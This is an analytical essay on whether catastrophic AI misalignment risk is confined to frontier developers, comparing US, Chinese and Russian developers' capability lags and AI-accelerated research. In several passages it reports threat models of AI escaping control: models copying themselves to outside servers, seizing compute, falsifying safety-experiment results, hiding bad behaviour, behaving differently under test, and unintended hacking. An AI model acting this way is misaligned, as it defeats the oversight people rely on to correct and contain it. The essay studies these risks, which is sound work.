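# Whether misalignment catastrophe risk is confined to frontier AI developers

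## What would it mean for the risk to be confined to frontier developers?

Misalignment catastrophe risk is the chance that an artificial intelligence system, acting on aims its developer did not intend, does enormous harm before anyone can stop it. Most discussion of it concerns frontier developers, the few organisations whose models are the most capable at a given time. If only their models could cause such a catastrophe, safety rules for a handful of companies would cover the risk. Those rules would miss part of it if developers some months or years behind could cause the same catastrophe, and that part may come from countries where foreign regulators have no power.

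### Misalignment, loss of control and misuse

Nobody writes out the behaviour of a modern AI model by hand. Developers train it: the model processes a very large number of examples, an algorithm adjusts it when it makes mistakes, and the result is a bundle of learned habits that no engineer chose one by one. Misalignment means that a system acts on aims or habits that its developer did not intend. ("Aim" is shorthand for a persistent pattern in what the system does, and implies nothing about consciousness.)

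The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes a small, harmless case in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old location. It could still navigate, but it had learned to reach a place instead of to collect coins, and during training both led to the same behavior.

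This definition depends on what the developer wanted. Bengio and colleagues use a wider one that can also include the intentions of users or society, but the narrow version separates objections to how a model departs from its developer's intentions from objections to the intentions themselves. Russian chatbots often refuse politically sensitive questions outright, according to a study cited in the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*. If the developers wanted those refusals, the models are aligned under the narrow definition, even if one dislikes what the developers wanted.

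Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Misalignment alone does not produce it. The coin agent was misaligned, but its makers could switch it off at any time. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some of the experts they cite find such scenarios implausible, while others consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, but their evidence predates December 2025, and models have become much more capable since.

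*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that published definitions of loss of control disagree about whether people could ever recover it, and proposed a scale instead. "Deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and containing it is difficult but possible. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with extinction as the example. "Catastrophe" could refer to either of the last two. A system presumably needs far less ability to wreck a country's power grid than to defeat every human attempt at recovery, so fewer developers will be close to building a system capable of catastrophe if the word means extinction.

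Misuse is different because a person intends the harm. Deliberately instructing a system to escape control would be misuse, even though control is lost. The distinction is less clear for weapons. A security service that builds an AI agent to break into a rival's networks intends the break-in, but if the agent spreads to networks nobody targeted and its makers cannot recall it, the spread is an accident. Stix and colleagues also point out that a system could escape control through a malfunction without being misaligned, which solving alignment would not prevent.

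### Weights, copies and safety training

A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. Finding good values for them is expensive. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The publisher cannot recall such a model or monitor what people do with it, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly".

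A second developer who further trains or edits a downloaded model produces a derivative model. Distillation is a looser kind of copying, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs to give it some of the other model's abilities, without needing the other model's weights.

Safety training is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. It adjusts the same weights as any other training, so anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. A copy starts with whatever good behaviour the original had, but only experiments can determine how much of it survives another developer's changes.

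Developers check models mostly by testing their behavior. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. This has weakened the check, because models may behave differently in real use. Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal workings, with the hope of exposing an unintended aim that never shows up in the model's answers.

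### Three groups of developers

The leading US companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, set the frontier. Chinese companies follow some months behind, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Both publish model weights. Developers in states such as Russia, Iran and North Korea are further behind, have trouble buying advanced chips and often depend on other people's models. Компьютерра's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026) reported that Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, put Russia about half a year behind China and China about as far behind the United States, though this is an interested party's estimate.

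Russia is the best documented of the three states, and its dependence is partial and shifting. The newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five Russian model families and concluded that all except Sberbank's GigaChat are built on Qwen, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Yandex, the country's main search company, acknowledged in its documentation that it had started from Qwen's weights because a full training cycle then takes roughly a tenth of the time. In September 2026, however, Yandex announced that it had built an 80-billion-parameter model from scratch without foreign components, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ, хорошо справляющийся с вопросами на русском языке* (2026).

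Sberbank has even become a supplier of models. On its model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, it offers the weights of the 432-billion-parameter model for download, along with a base version that others can train further.

Russian customers also use foreign models. On Yandex's own cloud platform, Yandex models handled only 54% of the text processed in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Qwen and DeepSeek together handled about 35%, and an open-weight model from OpenAI handled another 7.5%. A Russian think tank quoted in Sputnik's *报告：俄罗斯企业对中国人工智能模型的兴趣日益增长* (2026) says such models are attractive because a country short of computing power can download them, improve them and run them on its own infrastructure. Nothing technical stops an Iranian or North Korean developer from doing the same, but much less is publicly known about how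 far they have done so.

A "state developer" may be a government body that commissions a system for itself, or a firm that the state owns. OCCRP's *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* describes PAUK, a planned tool that would let officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, search collected material through a chatbot, initially with 30 users. Russia's Finance Ministry holds half of Sberbank, according to the Indian think tank Gateway House.

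A private firm may also work under state direction. In *Russia's place in the AI race*, Pozychanyuk summed up the message of a Russian AI bill as "if you want to prosper, work with the state". The Atlantic Council explains that the law that followed in July 2026 created two favoured categories of AI model. A "sovereign" model must stay under a Russian developer's control throughout its life, while a "national" one may include foreign open-licence components. Both must pass a government check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional" values.

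These arrangements differ in who decides how much testing is enough and who has the authority to switch a system off. A security service with 30 users decides both privately, while a bank that publishes its model's weights at least lets outsiders examine the model.

### Three readings of the claim

People who say that the risk is confined to the frontier could mean any of the following:

- **The exclusive claim:** only frontier systems can cause such a catastrophe.
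- **The timing claim:** frontier systems will reach the danger first.
- **The share claim:** frontier developers carry most of the total risk.

The exclusive claim implies the share and timing claims, but the timing claim implies neither of the others. Suppose that three leading companies build systems able to cause a catastrophe, that twenty trailing developers build equally able ones a year later, and that each of the 23 runs the same 1% chance of disaster. The timing claim is true because the leaders got there first. The exclusive claim is false because the trailing developers can also cause a catastrophe. The share claim is false too, since the leaders account for only 3/23 of the total risk, or about 13%. Trailing developers can therefore account for most of the risk without being more careless, if there are enough of them. This example assumes that the leaders' systems leave the world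 much as it was. The shares would be different if one of those systems caused a catastrophe, or strengthened everyone's defences so much that later systems could do little harm.

"Frontier" also refers to a developer's rank rather than a fixed level of ability. In two years, a trailing developer's model may well be more capable than today's best model. Evidence that dangerous abilities appear at the frontier is therefore not enough to show that the risk is confined to frontier developers. Trailing developers must also never reach that level of ability, or something must have made it harmless by the time they do.

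Official documents rarely separate the timing claim from the exclusive one. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, located "particular safety risks" at the frontier, and Bengio and colleagues likewise concentrate on risks that arise there. Both wordings fit the timing claim without implying the exclusive one. The Singapore Consensus discusses open weights in terms of misuse and associates loss of control with "automated frontier AI development", so an accident with a modified open-weight model doesn't fit clearly under either heading.

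### Splitting the risk into factors

The disagreement becomes easier to locate if one breaks a developer's risk into a product:

Risk = P(the system is capable enough) × P(it is misaligned, given the care taken) × P(nobody stops it)

The chance of misalignment here assumes that the system is capable enough, and the chance that nobody stops it assumes that it is both capable and misaligned. Bengio and colleagues use similar conditions: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and an enabling deployment environment. Their deployment environment covers what a system can reach and is permitted to do, but whether anybody stops the system also depends on actors such as other governments, network operators and rival companies with stronger systems.

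Because the factors multiply, a low value for one can offset high values for the others. Some invented figures show how:

| | Capable enough | Misaligned | Nobody stops it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | 90% | 5% | 10% | 0.45% |
| Trailing developer, short lag | 30% | 20% | 30% | 1.8% |
| Trailing developer, long lag | 5% | 20% | 30% | 0.3% |

A trailing developer is four times as dangerous as the leader if it is only a short way behind. A long enough lag makes it safer than the leader, but only while that lag lasts.

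On capability, the leading US companies appear to pose the most risk, with the Chinese companies not far behind, and developers in isolated states look safest. Bryanski and Fabrichnaya reported for Reuters in June 2026 that a Sberbank executive had conceded that his company's "sovereign AI" would at first be "not as smart" as the American and Chinese competition. But developers can download models as well as train their own, so a shortage of chips holds them back less than it would if they had to train every model from scratch, though running a very large model still takes a lot of hardware.

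Misalignment appears more likely among trailing developers, given the care they take. They have fewer resources to spend on safety, and the pressure to catch up may tempt them to skip some of it. Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch, complained that Russia's AI law fundamentally ignores security, according to bne IntelliNews. However, a developer that copies a model may inherit some of its safety training. The leaders may also face a harder problem, since early evidence reviewed by Bengio and colleagues suggests that more capable systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviours that training rewards by mistake. On balance, I expect the risk of misalignment to be higher among trailing developers, but appearances are less reliable for this factor than for the others.

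A system seems more likely to go unstopped if its developer is a state, especially a ministry or security service, which can connect it to a military network without telling anyone who might object. Stix and colleagues class military settings as high-stakes, but they also class AI research and development that way, and frontier companies use their own systems for that work. A more capable system is also harder to stop, whoever built it, while a trailing developer's system might face defenders who have a more capable one.

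When one developer modifies another's model, the risk from the derivative model could be counted against either of them. If a Russian firm modifies a Chinese model and loses control of it, the Chinese company supplied most of the capability, but the Russian firm chose how carefully to test the result and where to deploy it. The most workable rule is to count the risk against whoever last trained the model, since that developer had the last chance to catch the fault. Counting it against the original publisher would attribute more of the risk to developers nearer the frontier, and would make the share claim look stronger whenever that publisher was a frontier company.

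## Why might the danger sit only with the most capable developers?

The exclusive claim is true only if the risk from every trailing developer is close to zero, however carelessly that developer works. The case for it therefore has to rest on capability or containment. Put as strongly as possible, it goes like this:

1. A catastrophe takes abilities that only the best systems have.
2. Those systems run inside the developer for months before anyone else can use them, so the danger arises there.
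3. AI now speeds up AI research, and helps most where the AI is best, so the lead grows.
4. Trailing developers lack the computing power to run a dangerous system at scale.
5. If a trailing developer's system escapes control anyway, the leaders' stronger systems can contain it.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about research speed. If the leaders' advantage doesn't grow, a trailing developer's models will eventually reach the dangerous level too. There is a separate dispute about whether the leaders' systems could contain an escaped one.

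### Dangerous abilities and hidden models

To escape control permanently, a system would have to get past its developer's monitoring, copy itself to other machines, obtain money and hardware, and survive attempts by companies and governments to shut it down. Those trying to stop it also use AI, so a model that could have beaten the defences of 2024 might fail badly against those of 2027. This is the best reason to think that the danger comes only from the most capable system, which a trailing developer's model never is. The reasoning is weaker for a catastrophe that people can eventually contain.

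Even frontier models may not have been capable enough to cause a catastrophe until recently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15, 2026 was low, though it thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR assessed only one danger, AI that automates research, at one company with its own safeguards. A careless developer might not be able to run the same models as safely.

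The most capable AI system at any moment is usually unavailable to the public. Delaney and Acharya (2025) pointed out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. Companies delay release partly to test the models. A company may also gain more by keeping a model that can do a researcher's work for its own research than by selling access, which would give rivals the same help.

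During those months the model may have access to the company's code and training infrastructure. Delaney and Acharya argue that a misaligned model could take over computing resources, copy itself to outside servers or pass subtle biases on to the models it helps to train. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) add in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that an agent could sabotage safety work by falsifying the results of safety experiments or failing to report bad behaviour in the models it is supposed to grade. Someone who later copies a released model gets an older system that has at least been through the company's tests.

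The gap between internal and public models may now be growing. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. If Anthropic keeps developing models during the pause, its best system will move further ahead of anything outsiders can use.

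Ministries and state banks also run their models internally, either before releasing them or instead of releasing them, and may give them just as much access to their own systems as frontier developers do. Internal deployment therefore explains why the danger would appear at the frontier first, but it gives little support to the claim that the danger exists only there.

Theft could also give a trailing developer a frontier model. Delaney and Acharya warned that a state wanting to move from fast follower to leader would need to steal internal models, because released ones come months too late. They noted that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with the second of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND. The fifth level is meant to withstand the world's best attackers.

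### Has AI sped up AI research?

The best evidence that AI R&D has accelerated comes from a single company, Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

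Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's central estimate was that progress on this index had accelerated to 1.9 times its old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). Adding the latest unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

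The result depends on the method. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

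Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently expects rivals to speed up if they learn what it knows, so its lead rests partly on secrecy.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in a private version of the same report that the speed-up had plausibly exceeded that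 factor.

On November 10 the company declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The declaration is therefore a forecast. A day earlier, the company had published test results for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and said, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The people who made the forecast know more than anyone outside the company, but the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) noted for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR took no payment for its work.

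In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In this process, AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

He also linked it to a faster launch schedule, but a company can release models more often without improving them any faster. Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so a lab may need more and more help just to keep a steady pace. AI could be a major factor in Google's progress even if that progress is no faster than before.

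On this evidence, AI has probably about doubled the pace at Anthropic, but it is unclear whether other frontier companies have seen the same. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and nobody has made a comparable measurement at a trailing developer. The doubling therefore shows a growing lead only if trailing developers have not sped up as well.

### How a lag of months could become a large difference in ability

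Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains the loop in terms of "effective compute", her measure of a model's capability. It combines the computing power used in training with "compute multipliers", the better algorithms that researchers find to get more out of the same chips.

Effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose computing power and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, two in total. If the total doubles to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI.

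Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so their labour is only one input to finding better algorithms. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two inputs matter equally:

Rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same hardware, making two to three times as many discoveries takes four to nine times the labour. The labour needed rises further as ideas get harder to find, and she guesses that it is now about ten times. She finds this surprisingly consistent with informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

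In this loop, AI supplies extra labour that finds better algorithms, those algorithms produce a better AI, and the better AI does more of the next round's work. Clymer and colleagues describe a second route, in which a model trains on data it wrote and so gets better at writing such data. They call both routes speculative. Progress keeps accelerating only if the AI's help grows faster than the research gets harder. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

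Now suppose a trailing developer is six months behind when the loop starts. The leader doubles its pace for a year, then doubles it again for another year. The table shows the gap in ability between them, measured in years of progress at the old pace.

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing developer keeps the old pace | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Trailing developer repeats the leader's path six months later | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

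Once progress speeds up, a lag measured in months is a poor guide to the difference in ability. If only the leader benefits from AI research, the difference in ability grows ninefold in two years, although the lag only grows from 6 months to 15. If the trailing developer gets the same help, always six months late, the lag never changes, but the difference in ability still quadruples because the leader makes more progress in any six months.

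Trailing developers do seem to be getting some of the help. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the Chinese model Kimi K3 in his newsletter *Import AI 465*. By its developer's account, K3 wrote a compiler for AI chips that matched or beat standard tools on the benchmarks it supported, and designed a small chip in a single 48-hour run without human help. The developer did not say that any of this work went into training K3, but it planned to publish the weights, which would let others use the model for their own research. Released frontier models can also help their makers' rivals. The more the leaders keep their best models to themselves, the more closely the situation matches the table's first row.

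The leaders also have a commercial reason to keep pursuing recursive self-improvement. Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

### Computing power

Chips are the most concrete obstacle for a trailing developer. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic alone has signed commitments for $895.4 billion of computing power. No developer in Russia, Iran or North Korea could commit close to that much.

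Hardware matters after training as well, because it limits how many copies of a model can run and how long each can work on a problem. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a summary of the June 2026 paper *From AGI to ASI* by Google DeepMind researchers led by Shane Legg, superintelligence could emerge even if no single model ever got past human level. A thousand copies, growing tenfold each year, would become 100 million in five years, and so many fast copies with shared knowledge would together count as a superintelligence. A developer with the same model and a thousandth of the hardware could run 100,000 copies, which would be a much smaller threat but could still do harm.

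How much protection this gives depends on how much computing power a dangerous system needs, which nobody knows. Clymer and colleagues define a threshold at which AI agents could improve themselves to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help. Their definition allows up to 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training. Only the largest companies could cross the threshold if it required computing power near the top of that range, but a trailing developer could if it required an amount near the bottom.

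An escaped system also need not stay on its developer's machines. Clymer and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves onto the internet, acquire resources and become extremely dangerous only after months or years of further improvement. A chip shortage limits the hardware such a system starts with, but how much it later acquires depends on how well everyone else guards theirs. Better algorithms also make a chip shortage less of an obstacle. If a new algorithm gets ten times as much out of each chip, any developer that learns of it can reach a given level of ability with a tenth of the chips.

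### What if danger begins at a fixed level?

The main objection to the view that only the most capable developers pose this risk is that the size of their lead may not matter. Clymer and colleagues define catastrophic capabilities in absolute terms, as enough to disrupt key government institutions or to kill tens of millions of people. If a certain level of ability is enough to do that, trailing developers will reach it later too.

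Suppose the leader in the example above reaches the dangerous level after one year. A trailing developer that keeps the old pace gets there 18 months after the leader. If AI speeds up its research as it did the leader's, it gets there only six months after the leader, a year sooner than at the old pace. So the feedback loop can widen the lead and still make the trailing developer dangerous sooner.

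Those who think the risk is confined to frontier developers can reply that a second dangerous system with the same level of ability would do less harm than the first. By then, people may have repaired the software it would attack, governments will have had a warning, and the leading developers' systems may be helping to defend against attacks. Delaney and Acharya call the time between a model's internal use and its release an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the new model to find and fix weaknesses.

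This is a good reply if the buffer is long and people use it, but fast progress shortens it. Clymer and colleagues expect safety tests and government measures to fall further behind as AI development accelerates. They noted in 2025 that the US and UK safety institutes assessed models only before external release. A government that learns of a new ability on release day has lost most of its time to prepare.

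In a grimmer version of the reply, the world has changed because the leaders have already lost control. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has predicted very rapid progress, with a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months, but also records many sceptics. On that schedule, a developer a year behind might never reach dangerous capabilities. But this argument works only if the frontier catastrophe happens. If its probability is 20%, trailing developers still reach those capabilities in the other 80% of cases.

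### Who argues for confinement, and who assumes it?

Few people openly defend the exclusive claim. Christiano's forecast supports the timing claim. Delaney and Acharya come closest to the share claim, arguing that the most capable systems pose the biggest risks to society. Clymer and colleagues address all four of their recommendations to frontier developers, but also warn that AI systems could become extremely dangerous after leaving those developers' hands.

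People assume that the risk is confined to frontier developers much more often than they argue for it. Clark observes that most ideas about AI policy and safety depend on a small number of companies running proprietary models, where someone can intervene. He argues that publishing the weights of a model as strong as Kimi K3 would completely change that.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the most prominent example of policy aimed at the largest developers. President Donald Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, all of them US companies, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of control over frontier models:

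- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest and receives their reports

They also pledged to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed such incidents. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

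These terms contain no argument that only the signatories could lose control of an AI system. No Chinese company signed, although some are only months behind. The White House most likely started with the companies that were easiest to involve, which it could have done while believing that others are dangerous too. Still, anyone who treats the accord as covering the risk of losing control has accepted the exclusive claim, or something close to it, without defending it.

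Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has made a similar proposal. According to Clark, he wants a US standards body to decide which models count as "frontier" and to test them, with companies at first sharing models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. A model that fell just short of the definition would escape these tests however dangerous it was. Even if the danger is confined to frontier developers, a review that starts 30 days before release would miss most of the months when a model is in use inside the company, which is when the danger would arise.

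## How far behind are the trailing developers?

In the first half of 2026, the best Chinese models were about four to eight months behind the best released US models, depending on the test. There is much less evidence about Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the best guide to how far behind they are is which models their developers can download.

Testers usually measure a lag by finding an older frontier model that performs about as well as the trailing one and counting the months between the two releases. This backward-looking gap is different from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the trailing developer will take to reach today's frontier and depends on how fast that developer improves. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, had a backward-looking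 gap of about five months and a forward-looking gap of between eight and nine. The forward-looking gap matters more here because it is the delay between the leader acquiring a dangerous ability and the trailing developer acquiring it.

### What the government testers found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined them with a method from school testing called item response theory. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

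P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's scale, a model whose ability score equals a task's difficulty solves the task half the time, and each additional 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed as well as US models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and included some that developers could not have trained on. One of these is PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three public mathematics contests, the two models scored within three points of each other.

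Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability matched that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking ability but tests short and long tasks separately. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. The long test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore put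 the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Kimi K3 improved on GLM-5.2 but remained far from the frontier. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked for working attacks. The most capable US models gained full control, the most severe result, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% on average for the top US models.

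On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models did so in six and seven. That success matters for accidents as well as misuse because it means a model anyone can now download can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network unaided. However, the simulation had no active defenders, and the testers had told the model to attack.

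### Why the estimates disagree

| Model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, long simulated attack | almost 7 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 |

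Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. The two figures for Kimi K3 describe the same model in the same week. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, and scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. The Epoch Capabilities Index accounts for how hard each benchmark is, though Kimi K3's score on it was still preliminary.

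Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list, which contained no hacking tests and little serious mathematics. It also beat the best US models in a public ranking of front-end coding, which led Axios to publish *China just erased America's AI lead*. A week later the two institutes published their hacking results. The Axios headline was premature, but Kimi K3 did match the frontier on some kinds of coding.

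Trailing developers also have a reason to catch up on popular benchmarks first. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that developers improve more in the abilities where they lag. Its proposed explanation is that shared tests give everyone similar incentives, while diminishing returns may let weaker models catch up. Benchmark scores could then converge faster than ability at work that no leaderboard covers.

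Gaps expressed as percentages are even harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that China's gap with the US fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, reported a gap of about 3% in October, but Stanford's AI Index had already put the two countries' top models 2.7% apart in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). None of these figures can be converted into a lag in months. If two models both score above 95% on a test, the difference between their scores will be small even if they are far apart on harder work.

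Long tasks are a better guide to loss of control than short ones, because an escaped system would have to keep a plan going for days or weeks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the simulated attack and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also treats this test as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer long simulations.

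Test results also depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's ability. AISI did no special tuning and thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models as a result. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a prompt supplied by Z.ai. A ministry that spends months adapting one model to one job may well get better performance from it than a tester with a few weeks.

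Measuring from release dates, however, can understate the lag, because developers may use models internally before releasing them. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners on April 7, 2026, but some version of it had been available to staff since February 24. Counting from February 24 adds six weeks to any lag behind it.

These differences help explain why researchers disagree about whether the gap is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed, but *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that it had grown slightly, from three months in October 2025 to an average of four since January 2026. They could both be right, because AISI measured only hacking, while Edwards and Emberson measured a mixture of abilities. A change of one month is also small when new models arrive only every few months. Over a longer period, Epoch AI found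 that Chinese models had trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The recent figures are near the low end of that range, which is decent evidence that the gap is smaller than it used to be, but not that it is still shrinking.

### The gap in autumn 2026

*SoK*, a review from November 2026, found that open-weight models lag further behind in practical security work than on benchmarks. They were about 8 months behind closed models on benchmarks, but took up to 10 to 14 months to match the first AI system that could find and confirm software vulnerabilities at a high level. The 10 to 14 months is an upper bound, since a model may have had the ability before anyone demonstrated it. Publicly available systems of any kind took up to 7 to 9 months to match that first system, so much of the delay is between the leaders' best systems and what they offer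 the public.

Chinese developers may now be slowing down. A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts their access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and US companies have become better at blocking distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reported that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but might delay it until 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026) estimated in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

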